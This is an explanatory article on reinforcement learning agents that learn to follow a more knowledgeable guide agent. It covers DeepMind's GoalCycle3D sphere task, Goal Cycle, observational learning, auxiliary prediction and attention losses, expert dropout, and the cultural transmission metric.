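# Imitating a leading agent in reinforcement learning, and learned dependence on its behaviour

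## What it means for a learner to depend on a guide

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward for the outcome, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. When another agent in the same environment already knows the task, copying that agent is often the quickest way to get a high reward, so training can produce a habitual follower even if nobody intended it. The habit works as long as the other agent stays, performs well and pursues the same goal.

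*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind agent that moves through a simulated landscape and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in a certain order. The order changes from one run to the next, and nothing in the landscape reveals it. During training, a scripted bot sometimes visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers then introduced a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too and collected repeated penalties, even though its network received every penalty as an input and the reward was correct throughout.

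Papers on such cases call the more knowledgeable party an expert, demonstrator, leader, teacher or partner bot, and the one in training a novice, follower or student. Here, "guide" and "learner" cover all of these terms. A learner can use a guide without depending on it. It depends on the guide if its score falls when the guide disappears or misbehaves, even though it could have done better by using its own reward. If no policy could have found the way without the guide, the learner has only lost some help. The agent among the spheres, by contrast, had evidence against its guide at every wrong turn.

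### The basic vocabulary

The cycle at the centre of the subject, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, has few parts. At each time step the agent receives a state, selects an action, and gets back a reward and a new state. The rule by which it selects is its policy, usually written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, determine those probabilities. One run from start to finish is an episode: a game up to the win or the loss, or a robot's attempt until it arrives or falls over. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

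G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Training adjusts the agent's weights to make the expected return high. In the sphere task, the agent gets a reward of +1 for entering the correct next sphere, −1 for entering an incorrect one and 0 for going back into the sphere it just left. The first sphere of an episode always gives +1. An agent that enters four spheres and gets only the third wrong has an undiscounted return of 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 2.

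Many tasks are partially observable, meaning that the agent's state lacks some information relevant to its decision, contrary to the textbook assumption. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) built the sphere agent described in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*. They gave it a simulated laser scanner whose rays stop at the first object they hit, so obstacles hide whatever is behind them, and no sensor shows the correct order. Such an agent needs memory to repeat a route that it no longer sees anyone take. A recurrent neural network provides this memory by carrying internal activations from each step to the next, so that an action can depend on what the agent saw some time ago.

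### Reward as a training signal and reward as an observation

Whether an agent that keeps getting penalties can correct itself depends on where the reward goes.

During training, an algorithm uses reward as a training signal to change the agent's weights. Researchers usually test an agent with its weights fixed, so even a large penalty during testing doesn't change them. But designers may also feed the last reward into the network as an observation, alongside the sensor readings. A policy with fixed weights can then react to the reward as it can to anything else it observes.

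*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates the difference most clearly. The researchers gave the same reward both to the algorithm that tunes the weights and to the network itself. In one task, a two-armed bandit, the network chose between two levers, each of which paid out with its own unknown probability. Each episode had new probabilities and lasted 100 choices, and the network received its last action, its last reward and the trial number as inputs. After 20,000 training episodes, the researchers set the learning rate to zero, which froze the weights, and ran 300 new episodes. The network still adapted to each new pair of levers. Averaged over the five best of 100 training configurations, it lost less reward to bad choices than two standard hand-designed algorithms, though more than the Gittins index, the optimal method for this problem. When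 the researchers removed only the reward input, performance dropped to chance.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) arrived at the same arrangement in the same month in *RL²*, and described it as a fast learning process in the activations inside a slow one in the weights. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the current name for this kind of adaptation, in which an agent handles a new task by conditioning on its own history, without changing its weights.

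A network that receives its reward as an input may not learn to use it. In the bandit task, the payouts are the only evidence of which lever is better, so a network that ignored them would do no better than guessing, and training eliminates that behaviour. In the sphere task, a reliable guide's path already shows the order. As long as the guide is in view and right, a policy that copies blindly gets as much reward as one that also checks its reward input. The sphere agent did have this input, an idea Bhoopchand and colleagues took from the two 2016 papers, which is why Shah and colleagues can call it straightforward "in principle" for the agent to notice its errors. The input made correction possible, but training may never have given the network an incentive to learn it.

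*Stable Hadamard Memory* (2024) notes that the history on which a memory-equipped agent acts may exclude past rewards. An agent built this way and paired with a bad guide would not directly observe the penalties it received, so its failure to respond to them could reasonably be attributed to its design.

### Where the guide enters

A guide can stand inside the learner's environment, or its actions can be the target of training. The two set-ups fail differently.

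Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, give the first a precise form. Divide what the learner observes into a part u that its actions can affect and a part g, where the guide appears, that they cannot. If the learner takes action a, the probabilities of what comes next split into two factors:

P(u′, g′ | u, g, a) = P(u′ | u, a) × P_guide(g′ | g)

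The learner's action enters only the first factor, the guide's policy enters only the second, and the reward depends only on u and a. The guide is therefore a part of the environment that provides information. The learner earns nothing for staying close to the guide or resembling it, and can always ignore it, so the best policy with the guide in view is at least as good as the best policy without it. This holds only while the guide's policy stays the same. When that policy changes, the second factor changes too, and the learner is in effect in a different environment from the one it learned in.

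This is the setting of social learning, which *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) defines as learning by observing the behaviour of other agents in the same environment. The learners in the paper cannot read the guide's actions or observations directly, and they do not share in the guide's rewards.

Imitation learning, by contrast, trains an agent to reproduce the behaviour in a chosen set of expert demonstrations. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the training data pair observations o with the actions a* that the guide took, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to minimise

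−Σ log π(a* | o)

which is small when the learner gives high probability to whatever the guide did. The task's own reward appears nowhere in this formula. If the guide turned left by mistake, then left is the correct answer as far as training is concerned.

Whether the guide is part of the environment or was a training target matters when things go wrong. A guide in the environment is normally still there at test time, and the learner responds to it as it moves, so replacing the guide can change the learner's behaviour within the same episode. A guide that served as a training target is usually gone by then, and nothing it does later affects the learner. However, the learner's weights already reflect the guide's past mistakes, as well as any choices it based on facts the learner cannot see. The loss of return caused by those choices is known as the imitation gap.

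Actual systems blur this line. The sphere agent earned reward only for its own visits, but its training also included an auxiliary loss (an additional error for the algorithm to reduce) on its predictions of the partner bot's position relative to itself. This loss pushed the network to keep track of the bot, although nothing rewarded following it. Other forms of help fall on neither side of the line. In *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) review methods in which an adviser adds to the reward, edits the state or intervenes in the choice of action. They also object to treating every helper as part of the environment, because an agent that hears the advice "left" would then have to learn from scratch what the word means.

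### Why following is often sensible

Following a guide is often the best way for a learner to increase its own reward. One reason is that exploring can lose reward. In the grid world that Ndousse and colleagues designed, three identical-looking tiles give +1 in the right order and −1.5 out of order, with the first tile always safe. A blind guess at the second tile is right half the time, so its expected immediate reward is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1.5) = −0.25. A learner with a good memory could recover the loss over the rest of the episode, but one that still makes many mistakes cannot. All the agents that trained alone on this task learned to take the first tile and then stop, for a return of 1. The sphere task has a smaller penalty, but a random guess is less likely to be right. Either direction around the correct cycle counts, so a random order of n spheres is correct with probability 2/(n − 1)!,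 which is 1/3 for four spheres, 1/12 for five and 1/60 for six.

The other reason is that the guide may know something the learner cannot easily find out. Borsa and colleagues hid a goal in one of eight corners spread over two rooms and told only the guide which corner it was. A learner that ignored the guide had to visit the corners in turn, while one that watched it could head for the correct room. After some training, learners with a guide in view did markedly better than learners alone. When the learner was given a full view of the map with the goal marked on it, the guide's presence made no difference to final performance. Guides can also help without extra information. Those used by Ndousse and colleagues were only more skilled than the learners, yet learners equipped to model what they saw still benefited from them.

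Following a guide also generalizes well to new environments. Borsa and colleagues point out that a follower only has to solve the local problem of staying close, while the guide does the planning. Their agent, trained in smaller layouts, found goals in a nine-room layout without further training, provided the guide was there.

### Three tests of dependence

Researchers can test how a learner depends on its guide by removing the guide, letting it make errors, or having it pursue a different goal. Bhoopchand and colleagues ran all three tests on the same agent, which they named MEDAL-ADR after the ingredients of its training. The results did not agree, so one test is not enough to show that an agent is robust in general.

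When the guide left partway through an episode, the agent kept running the route it had seen. The researchers also added random noise to the guide's movements, which the agent had never encountered in training. It could still work out and remember the route with up to 30% noise, and could follow the guide successfully at 50%. But when the guide took a wrong route, the agent took it too, and when such a guide then left, the agent repeated the wrong route on its own. The paper's evidence for this last finding is plots of single episodes, which is weak by itself, but the scores that Shah and colleagues later published for the same agent also support it.

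The mismatch arises because the tests require different, and partly opposite, abilities. A noisy guide is still heading for the right spheres, so its path shows the correct order despite some wobble, and the learner does best to keep trusting it. When the guide has left, the learner needs memory or the ability to search alone. A guide with a different aim may move smoothly and purposefully, so its motion alone may not reveal the problem. To detect it, the learner has to compare the guide's route with the rewards the learner itself receives, and then act on the comparison. Memory does not help with this, and it harmed the MEDAL-ADR agent, because the ability that let the agent continue after the guide left also made it retain the wrong route.

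A learner that succeeds with a misdirected guide may still fail without one. It could drop any guide whose path brings penalties and then stand idle, because it never learned to look for the order on its own. Borsa and colleagues' agent behaved much like this once they removed its guide. They describe it as "quite lost". It went to a goal if one was in sight and otherwise waited in the starting room for the guide to appear.

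The effect of a guide's absence can depend on when the absence begins. The MEDAL-ADR agent coped when its guide left halfway through, but it could not solve the task if there was no guide from the start. Anyone who reports that a learner manages without its guide should therefore say whether the learner saw a demonstration first.

Bignold and colleagues list accuracy, availability and consistency as limits on the usefulness of a source of help. Availability corresponds to the first test. Accuracy, however, does not distinguish a guide that makes mistakes on the way to the right place from one that reliably goes to the wrong place, and the second can be perfectly consistent. The earlier experiments provide little evidence about such guides. Ndousse and colleagues trained learners beside imperfect experts but left experts with different goals to future work, and Borsa and colleagues reported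 only a preliminary study of how closely a guide's motivation has to match the learner's.

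## How reward alone can teach an agent to follow another

An agent can learn to follow a guide even if its reward does not depend on the guide. Early in training, the agent's movements are close to random, and in some episodes it happens to move the same way as the guide. If those episodes bring more reward than others, the algorithm makes such movements more likely whenever the guide is in view. Whether this happens depends on what information the guide has that the learner lacks, and on whether the learner's network detects the guide.

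### A guide that knows where the goal is

Borsa and colleagues tested the idea in their mazes, where the guide always knew which corner held the goal. They used A3C, a common algorithm that trains a policy and an estimate of the return to expect from each state. The learner saw the maze from above as a stack of grids, with separate grids for the walls, the learner, the guide and the goal. The researchers left out the guide's grid, the goal's grid or both to create versions of the task that were otherwise identical.

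With this full view, the guide helped only when the goal was hidden, though it did not slow training when the goal was visible. The guide mattered more in larger mazes. In the largest training layout, lone learners sometimes failed to find a hidden goal, while learners with a guide succeeded almost immediately because they had already learned to use the guide in the smaller layouts.

In another set of experiments, the learner saw only a window the size of one room, centred on itself, so it had to keep up with the guide to learn from it. In a single room the guide brought no benefit. In the two largest layouts, learners with a guide did as well as or slightly better than lone learners that had the goal's grid. In the full-view experiments, the guide was useless when the goal was visible. Here it could still help because the goal's grid, cropped to a small window, shows the goal only when the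 learner is already near it, and until then the guide knows more. Both results fit Ndousse and colleagues' summary of this work, which is that learners gained from the guide only when it used information hidden from them.

Borsa and colleagues distinguish two ways of using such a guide. A learner can imitate it, which means inferring each of the guide's actions from at least two successive observations and then doing the same. Or it can use the guide's path to work out which task it is facing, and then solve that task by itself. If some function h of the guide's observed path gives the goal t, the learner can use the policy

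π(a | u, g) = π*_t(a | u), with t = h(g)

where π*_t is the best policy for a known goal t, and g and u are again the learner's view of the guide and the rest of its observations. Such a learner could leave the guide as soon as the goal was clear. The trained agents did not do this. They looked for the guide, got as close to it as they could and followed it all the way. The reward gave them little reason to do anything else, since a learner just behind the guide arrives at almost the same time as one that has worked out the goal.

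In the small-window experiments, the learner came to rely mainly on the guide's behaviour, even when other information was available. Its final performance was the same whether or not it had the goal's grid. The researchers conclude that the guide's behaviour was the only information the learner had come to use, but this is slightly too strong, because the same agents still went to a visible goal after the guide was gone.

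### Why a fully informed learner has no reason to follow

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the 2022 DeepMind paper on the sphere agent, briefly explains why hidden information matters so much. It argues that reinforcement learning cannot teach an agent to follow in a fully observed, tabular world where the guide's behaviour doesn't affect the learner's reward. "Fully observed" means that the learner's state includes every fact that determines its reward. "Tabular" means that the learner stores a separate value for each pair of state and action, as in a lookup table, so updating one entry leaves the others unchanged.

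To learn to follow, an agent must earn reward in states where the guide's behaviour tells it something. In a fully observed world, those states already contain everything that determines the reward, so the guide's behaviour adds nothing. The two-factor formula from the previous section makes this precise. Let Q(u, g, a) be the best return the learner can expect after taking action a. Then

Q(u, g, a) = R(u, a) + γ Σ P(u′ | u, a) P_guide(g′ | g) max Q(u′, g′, a′)

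where the sum runs over all next states and the maximum over all next actions a′. Start with every Q at zero and apply the formula repeatedly, which brings the values ever closer to the optimal ones if γ is below 1. After one round, Q equals R(u, a), which does not contain g. If g is absent after any round, it is also absent after the next, because the maximum is then the same for every g′ and the guide's probabilities simply add up to 1. The best action therefore depends on u alone. A learner might still move with the guide when two actions are equally good, but nothing in its reward favours that.

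The sphere task breaks two of these assumptions. The first is full observation, because the correct order is hidden. Write t for such a hidden fact. The learner can then only weigh the possibilities by how likely they are:

expected reward = Σ P(t | what the learner has seen) × R(u, a, t)

A guide that acts on t changes these probabilities. In the maze with eight possible corners in two rooms, each corner starts with a probability of 1/8. If the guide heads straight into the left-hand room, only the four corners there remain, at 1/4 each. The learner's best move may now be different even though u is the same.

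The agent also uses a neural network, because a simulated landscape has far too many possible scenes for a table. The network applies the same weights to every scene and responds in similar ways to scenes with similar features, so a rule such as "go where the other avatar goes" can spread from the episodes in which it earned reward to all others. In principle, this could produce following even when the learner has all the information it needs. The DeepMind experiments cannot show whether it does, because the order was hidden in all of them. The fully informed learners of Borsa and colleagues come closest to a test. They scored the same with and without a guide, which does not establish whether they were following it.

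### Goal Cycle and the missing gradient

An algorithm that learns only from reward may never learn to follow another agent, even when following would earn more reward. Ndousse and colleagues showed this in Goal Cycle, their 13-by-13 grid world with three identical-looking tiles and a penalty for entering them out of order. The tiles and some obstacles appear in random positions each episode, and the learner sees only a 7-by-7 patch of the grid.

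The guides are also trained agents, and in each episode they have to find the order before their route can reveal it. Training at the full penalty produces agents that avoid the tiles, so the researchers trained the guides with a low penalty first and then raised it.

The penalty also gives the learners a reason to watch the guides. When Ndousse and colleagues removed it, the learners developed solitary policies much like the guides' own. They could then try tiles at random without losing reward, so they had little to gain from watching the guide's route.

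With the penalty in place, following pays, but a standard algorithm still fails to learn it. The reason lies in the policy gradient, the rule by which many algorithms decide how to change the weights:

∇J = Σ ∇log π(a_t | s_t) × R_t

Here s_t and a_t are the learner's state and action at step t, and R_t is the discounted reward it receives from then on. Each term makes the learner's action more likely if the reward that followed was good, and less likely if it was bad. The guide's actions do not appear in the formula.

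Ndousse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task in which an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and gets reward only at the goal. Suppose a learner sees a guide open the door but never reaches the goal itself. The learner's R_t is zero at every step, so every term in the sum is zero, the weights don't change, and the learner learns nothing from what it saw.

Algorithms that learn the value of each action, such as Q-learning, have a similar problem. Their estimates start as small random numbers, so at first the network learns some connection between one state and the next. But as long as no reward arrives, training pushes all the estimates towards zero. A network that outputs zero everywhere then has no training error, even if it doesn't represent what happens when a door opens.

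In Goal Cycle the first tile always gives a reward, so the learner's return is not zero, but the argument still applies to everything after that tile. A learner that takes the first tile and then avoids the others gets no further reward, so R_t is zero for the rest of the episode, while the guides are demonstrating the order. If it tries another tile, it loses reward on average, and training makes it avoid the other tiles more.

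### Learning to predict what the guide will do

The remedy was to give the network a second task that does not depend on reward. Ndousse and colleagues added layers that take the current state and the learner's action and predict the next state, ŝ_{t+1}. Training then also reduces the average prediction error:

L = (1/T) Σ |s_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1}|

The state here is the image of the learner's surroundings. If a guide is in the image, the next image depends on where the guide goes, so the network must predict the guide's movement to predict the image well. In the earlier example, the door's opening produces an error unless the network predicted it, and that error changes the weights even if the learner receives no reward. The prediction layers share the lower part of the network, including its memory, with the policy, so whatever the network learns about guides by predicting them is also available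 when it chooses an action.

The next-image prediction loss needs no labels marking which pixels belong to another agent. It also doesn't force the learner to copy, so a learner that can predict a guide may still learn to avoid it if following it brings low reward. For comparison, the researchers trained other learners with a reconstruction loss, for which the network reproduces the current image and doesn't need to predict movement.

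They ran each variant with five random seeds, meaning five training runs that differ only in their random starting conditions.

| Training set-up | Guides present | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with prediction loss | No | All seeds stopped after one tile, for a return of 1 |
| Plain PPO | Yes | All seeds stopped at a return of 1 |
| PPO with reconstruction loss | Yes | 4 of 5 seeds beat the guides |
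| PPO with prediction loss | Yes | "The majority" of seeds beat the guides |

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a common policy-gradient algorithm. In the first two rows, neither the guides nor the extra loss was enough alone. The paper gives no exact count for the prediction loss, but a majority of five is at least three. The figure of 4 out of 5 may also belong to the agents trained with the prediction loss, because the paper's appendix uses the abbreviation for the reconstruction loss when it describes them.

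Runs also either reached the guides' level or failed to learn at all, so Ndousse and colleagues report no confidence intervals. They say that prediction worked better than reconstruction, but five runs per variant are weak evidence for that, since one failed run changes the average a lot. The contrast with plain PPO is clearer, because if the loss made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 42 chance that all four successes among the ten runs would fall in the group with the loss.

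The successful learners beat their guides partly by waiting while the guides took the penalties for finding the correct order of the tiles. After training with three tiles, the learners could also follow new guides in a version with four tiles, in a four-room layout and in a maze, which shows that they had learned more than a route. In these new settings, they did better than agents trained alone or by behavioural cloning.

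### The sphere task in three dimensions

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) call their sphere task GoalCycle3D in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, the journal version of the 2022 DeepMind paper. It adapts Goal Cycle to a physical simulation with bumpy ground and obstacles that the agent must walk around, jump over or crouch under. The agent controls five continuous movements at once, including turning and jumping. The spheres' positions and order change between episodes.

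The rewards are the same as those given earlier. After a mistake, the agent continues as if the wrong sphere had been its first. The chance of guessing a correct order for n spheres is 2/(n − 1)!. With three spheres it would be 1, since both possible cycles would be correct. The researchers always used at least four.

An agent that knows only part of the order scores much lower than one that knows all of it. In the supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*, a scripted bot in a flat world with five spheres scored an average of 23.5 when it ran the full cycle, 12.6 when it repeated a stretch of four spheres and 1.2 when it repeated a stretch of two. A learner therefore gains most by staying with its guide for a whole round.

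The guides in training were scripted bots called oracles, because the simulation gives them the correct order. They find their way with the Unity game engine's navigation tool and follow simple rules for jumping and crouching. They always follow the correct order, though not always by the shortest path. Unlike the guides in Goal Cycle, they start with the information the learner needs, so there is no early period when following them is a bad idea.

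### The attention loss and three ablations

The sphere agent also needed more than reward. Its auxiliary loss on the other player's relative position, which the researchers call an attention loss, is narrower than the prediction of a whole image. The network takes the output of its recurrent memory, adds the agent's current action, and estimates three coordinates. The loss is the sum of the absolute errors:

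L = |x̂ − x| + |ŷ − y| + |ẑ − z|

The true coordinates come from a sensor used only to compute this error. The policy never receives them as input, so the agent has to locate the guide with its laser scanner and doesn't need the sensor once trained. When no other player is visible, the loss is zero.

The researchers tried training the agent to predict the guide's past or future position, but predicting its present position gave the best results. Ndousse and colleagues had trained agents to predict the next step, but the researchers did not try this because little changes in a single step of a detailed 3D simulation. The agent attended more to the guide when the prediction loss had a higher weight, and the researchers settled on a weight of 10 relative to the main reinforcement learning loss.

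To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers used ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system and retrain it. They trained each version with ten seeds in small worlds with five spheres. When they removed any one of the guide, the memory or the attention loss, the agent's average score was 0, and so was its score on the CT metric, which measures how much an agent gains from its guide.

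Without a guide, the agent learned to avoid the spheres, giving up even the certain +1 for the first one. This version also lacked the attention loss, which has no target when there is no other agent to locate. It is effectively plain reinforcement learning, and its failure confirms that the task is very hard to learn alone.

The version without memory had a network of equal size but no recurrent connections. Bhoopchand and colleagues say it failed because it could not connect what it sees now with what it saw before. A score of zero is still surprising, because staying close to a visible bot should not require much memory. The training may have contributed, since it hid the bot for parts of each episode, when an agent with no memory can do little.

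The agent without the attention loss is the most informative case. It had a guide, a memory and a correct reward, and following the guide would have earned it more reward, yet according to the researchers it treated the other player as background noise. In the 2022 paper, the researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell, from the output of the agent's memory, whether the guide was visible. The classifier was accurate and relied on a handful of neurons when the agent had the attention loss, but without that loss its accuracy was low and no neuron stood out.

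Borsa and colleagues, however, trained agents to follow without an attention loss. Their learners had an easier start. They could find a goal by wandering, with no penalty for trying the wrong corner, so they received reward early in training. The guide also had its own grid in the input, so the network did not have to pick it out from a scene. The attention loss is therefore probably not essential to following in general, but it seems to matter where reward is hard to find and the guide is hard to notice.

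Even under the right conditions, the agent took time to learn to follow. In a simple world with four spheres, it first learned to move and explore, while its score improved little. It then learned to follow the bot, which was its first social skill. If training continued in the same world, the agent eventually learned to find the order of the spheres by experiment and no longer needed the bot. To keep following worthwhile, the researchers made the tasks harder as the agent improved, so that the bot always had an advantage.

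### What the learner has reason to track

The two extra losses push the network to represent different facts about the guide. In Goal Cycle, every agent changes colour from red to blue as it collects reward and turns red again after a penalty. Ndousse and colleagues call this a prestige cue, because people and animals tend to learn from those who seem successful. The colour is part of the image the network must predict, so the prediction loss somewhat encourages the network to represent how well a guide is doing.

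It is unclear whether the learners used the colours, because the paper has no comparison without them. In one test, the researchers added two randomly moving agents to the maze alongside the skilled guides, and the learners still did better than the agents they were compared with. This doesn't show that the learners used the colours, because random movement is easy to recognise without them.

Human players in GoalCycle3D see each player's current score in a box above its avatar, but the sphere agent's scanner reports only that a ray has hit an avatar and how far away it is. During training, the attention loss corrects the network's errors about where the guide is, but no loss corrects its errors about whether the guide is right. The oracle bots always had the correct order, so they gave the network no examples of a wrong guide.

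The agent receives its own reward as an input, so it could judge a guide by the reward it gets each time it follows the guide into a sphere. But when the guide is always right, any penalty must come from the agent's own path. The agent may have brushed against the wrong sphere on the way, or visited one by itself before joining the guide's route. In either case, the best response is to follow the guide more closely.

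## What happens when the guide leaves

A learner that trains beside a guide in every episode gets no reward for being able to work alone. Its behaviour without the guide is a by-product of what it learned with the guide, and can get worse while its training score keeps improving.

### Growing reliance in Goal Cycle

Ndousse and colleagues saw this in one of their successful learners, which had trained with guides in every episode of their three-tile grid world. They tested it at different points in training, with and without the guides.

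Early on, the learner did well alone. It found the order of the tiles mostly through its own exploration, even though there were guides to watch. After about 500,000 episodes, it began to rely on them. Its score with guides present kept rising, while its score alone fell. The researchers watched it play and saw that it followed the guides when they were present and stopped exploring when they were absent.

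This is dependence in the full sense, because the learner had already shown it could do the task from its own reward. The guides seem to have first helped it learn to do the task alone and then made it lose that skill. Agents that trained alone on the same task never got past the first tile.

Nothing in the training objective prevented the loss. If every training episode includes guides, the algorithm increases the learner's expected return with guides and never measures its expected return without them. Following yields more reward than exploring, since the guides incur the penalties for finding the order. The same weights control the learner's behaviour with and without guides, so an update that improves its following can also damage its exploration, and no later update corrects the damage. Ndousse and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the presence of experts, and call the resulting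 solo behaviour "safe but conservative", because a learner that does not explore incurs no penalties.

The curves show that reliance can replace a skill the learner already had, but they come from a single training run, so how often this happens is unknown.

### Mixing solo and social episodes

The remedy was to change the training episodes. Ndousse and colleagues took the same learner at about 500,000 episodes and continued its training with 75% solo episodes and 25% social ones. The algorithm then in effect increased

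J = 0.75 J_solo + 0.25 J_social

and a loss of solo skill now lowered the training score.

The learner kept its ability to solve the three-tile task alone and ended up better at it than agents that had only ever trained alone. In this run, solo practice did little or no harm to its performance with guides. It did about as well with them as the copy that had continued with guides in every episode, both in the three-tile game and in a four-tile game it had not trained on.

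The researchers made the switch at about the time the reliance set in, so the experiment shows that solo episodes can preserve a skill, but not that they can restore one already lost. Ndousse and colleagues tried only this mixture and left a thorough comparison of mixtures to future work.

Borsa and colleagues withdrew the guide over the course of training in their mazes. According to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, their agent then learned to solve the nine-room maze entirely on its own. Their method could therefore produce a better agent than the one they described as "quite lost" without its guide.

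### The cultural transmission metric

Comparing solo and social scores shows whether a learner needs its guide, but not whether it can retain what the guide has shown it. Bhoopchand and colleagues designed the cultural transmission (CT) metric to measure both. They freeze the agent's weights and run it on the same task under three conditions. A_full is its score when the guide stays for the whole episode, A_solo its score when there is no guide, and A_half its score when the guide is there only for the first half. E is the guide's own score over a full episode. Then

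CT = ½(A_full − A_solo)/E + ½(A_half − A_solo)/E

The first term measures how much the learner gains from a guide that stays, and the second measures how much it gains from one that leaves halfway. Dividing by E makes results comparable across tasks with different maximum scores.

Suppose the guide scores 20. An independent learner also scores 20 in all three conditions, so both differences are zero and CT is 0. A learner that can only follow scores 20 with the guide, 0 alone and 10 when the guide leaves halfway, because it then stops scoring. Its CT is ½ × 20/20 + ½ × 10/20 = 0.75. A learner that follows and remembers scores 20, 0 and 20, so its CT is ½ + ½ = 1. The table adds three more cases.

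| Learner | A_full | A_solo | A_half | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows only | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Cannot do the task at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows and remembers imperfectly | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Follows, remembers and is half as good alone | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |

A CT near 0 can therefore mean either that the learner does not need the guide or that it has learned nothing, so readers need the raw scores as well. The agents that lacked a memory, a guide or the attention loss scored 0 because they had learned nothing. A CT of 0.75 is also ambiguous, and *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* acknowledges that the metric does not clearly distinguish perfect following from a mixture of imperfect following and imperfect recall.

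The last row of the table shows a more important property. Collecting the terms gives

CT = [½(A_full + A_half) − A_solo]/E

so any improvement in A_solo lowers CT unless the other scores rise too. The learner in the last row does at least as well as the pure follower in every condition, yet its CT is lower. If a learner never outscores its guide, it can reach a CT of 1 only by earning nothing alone. CT measures how much a learner benefits from its guide, and a learner that cannot start without one has the most to gain.

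CT also can't be used to tell whether a learner would keep following a guide that is wrong, because the researchers calculated it with guides that knew the correct order. A learner that always copies its guide and one that would abandon it after two penalties get the same three scores if the guide never leads them into a penalty. Using the formula with a bad guide wouldn't help. If the guide scored −20 and the learner copied it perfectly, with A_full and A_half both −20 and A_solo 0, the minus signs would cancel and CT would again be 1.

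To rule out that an agent had simply memorised routes during training, the researchers also measured CT on a set of new tasks, called probe tasks. The guide in these tasks was an avatar replaying a recording of a team member who knew the correct order. The agent could see the avatar but not bump into it. All the recordings came from one person, so they are weak evidence about how the agent would do with people in general.

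### Hiding the guide during an episode

Ndousse and colleagues removed the guides for whole episodes. Bhoopchand and colleagues instead hid the guide for parts of an episode, a method they call expert dropout. Let e_t be 1 if the guide is visible at step t and 0 if it is hidden. They define four schedules:

- **No dropout:** e_t is always 1.
- **Full dropout:** e_t is always 0.
- **Half dropout:** e_t is 1 for the first half of the episode and 0 for the rest. Episodes last 1,800 steps, so the guide disappears after step 900.
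- **Probabilistic dropout:** at each step, e_t switches to its other value with probability p and otherwise stays the same.

The CT metric uses the first three. The agents trained with dropout had the probabilistic schedule, so they could not predict when the guide would disappear or return.

For MEDAL-ADR, the DeepMind sphere agent, p started at 20/1800, and the training system could move it between 2/1800 and 40/1800. The average stretch with or without the guide lasts 1/p steps, which is 90 at the starting value and 45 to 900 over the whole range. The scripted bot that averaged 23.5 spheres in a 32-metre world needed about 77 steps per sphere, if its episodes had the usual length. At the starting value of p, a learner in such a world would typically see little more than one leg of the route before the guide vanished, and would have to work out the order from several glimpses.

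When dropout hides the guide during training, a learner that can only follow earns nothing. A learner that has retained the order in its recurrent network keeps collecting reward, so training strengthens the weights that retain it.

In a solo episode, the learner has no demonstration to remember, so only its own exploration can help it. Solo episodes mainly raise A_solo, while dropout mainly raises A_half. Dropout alone may be enough if the agent only has to finish a job after its guide leaves. If the agent must also start jobs without a guide, it needs solo episodes in training too.

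Bhoopchand and colleagues isolated the effect of dropout by comparing two agents that differed only in whether their guide disappeared during training, using the same worlds and number of seeds as in their other ablations. The agent whose guide was always visible scored higher early in training because it could follow all the time, but its CT was lower both in training and on the probe tasks. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that this agent became dependent on the guide and could not solve the task without it. It was trained much like Ndousse and colleagues' learners before the switch to mixed episodes, and it developed the same weakness in a very different simulation.

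### How long the demonstration lasts

To test memory over a longer period, Bhoopchand and colleagues ran episodes of ten consecutive 900-step trials, with the guide present only in the first. The spheres' positions and order stayed the same throughout, and the agent kept its memory from one trial to the next. Some guides were scripted bots and others were recordings of humans.

The agent trained without dropout could not continue even in the first trial after the guide left. MEDAL-ADR kept up a good score for several trials. Its training episodes had been only two trials long, so it remembered the route for longer than training had required.

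The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because only MEDAL-ADR was trained with automatic domain randomisation (ADR), which adjusts task difficulty during training. The earlier comparison, in which only dropout differed, is better evidence that dropout was responsible.

The researchers also checked that the agent's route came from the guide. They borrowed a test from studies of animal imitation, in which a task has two equally good solutions and the animal sees only one. In the sphere task, the two solutions are the two directions around the cycle. The guide demonstrated one direction, and across 1,000 trials every full cycle the agent completed went the same way. An agent that found the order by itself would have no reason to prefer that direction.

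It remains unclear whether the agent remembers a path through the landscape or the order of the spheres, because both lead to the same behaviour as long as the spheres stay where they are. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the spheres when the guide disappears while keeping their order. An agent that remembered only a path would then fail.

The agent's network contains signals that could help it switch from following the guide to remembering. In the example episodes Bhoopchand and colleagues plotted, the few neurons that indicate the guide's presence changed their activity sharply when the guide disappeared. Another neuron is active while the agent is inside a sphere, regardless of whether it is following a guide or what reward it receives. The researchers think this neuron tracks the repeating structure of the task.

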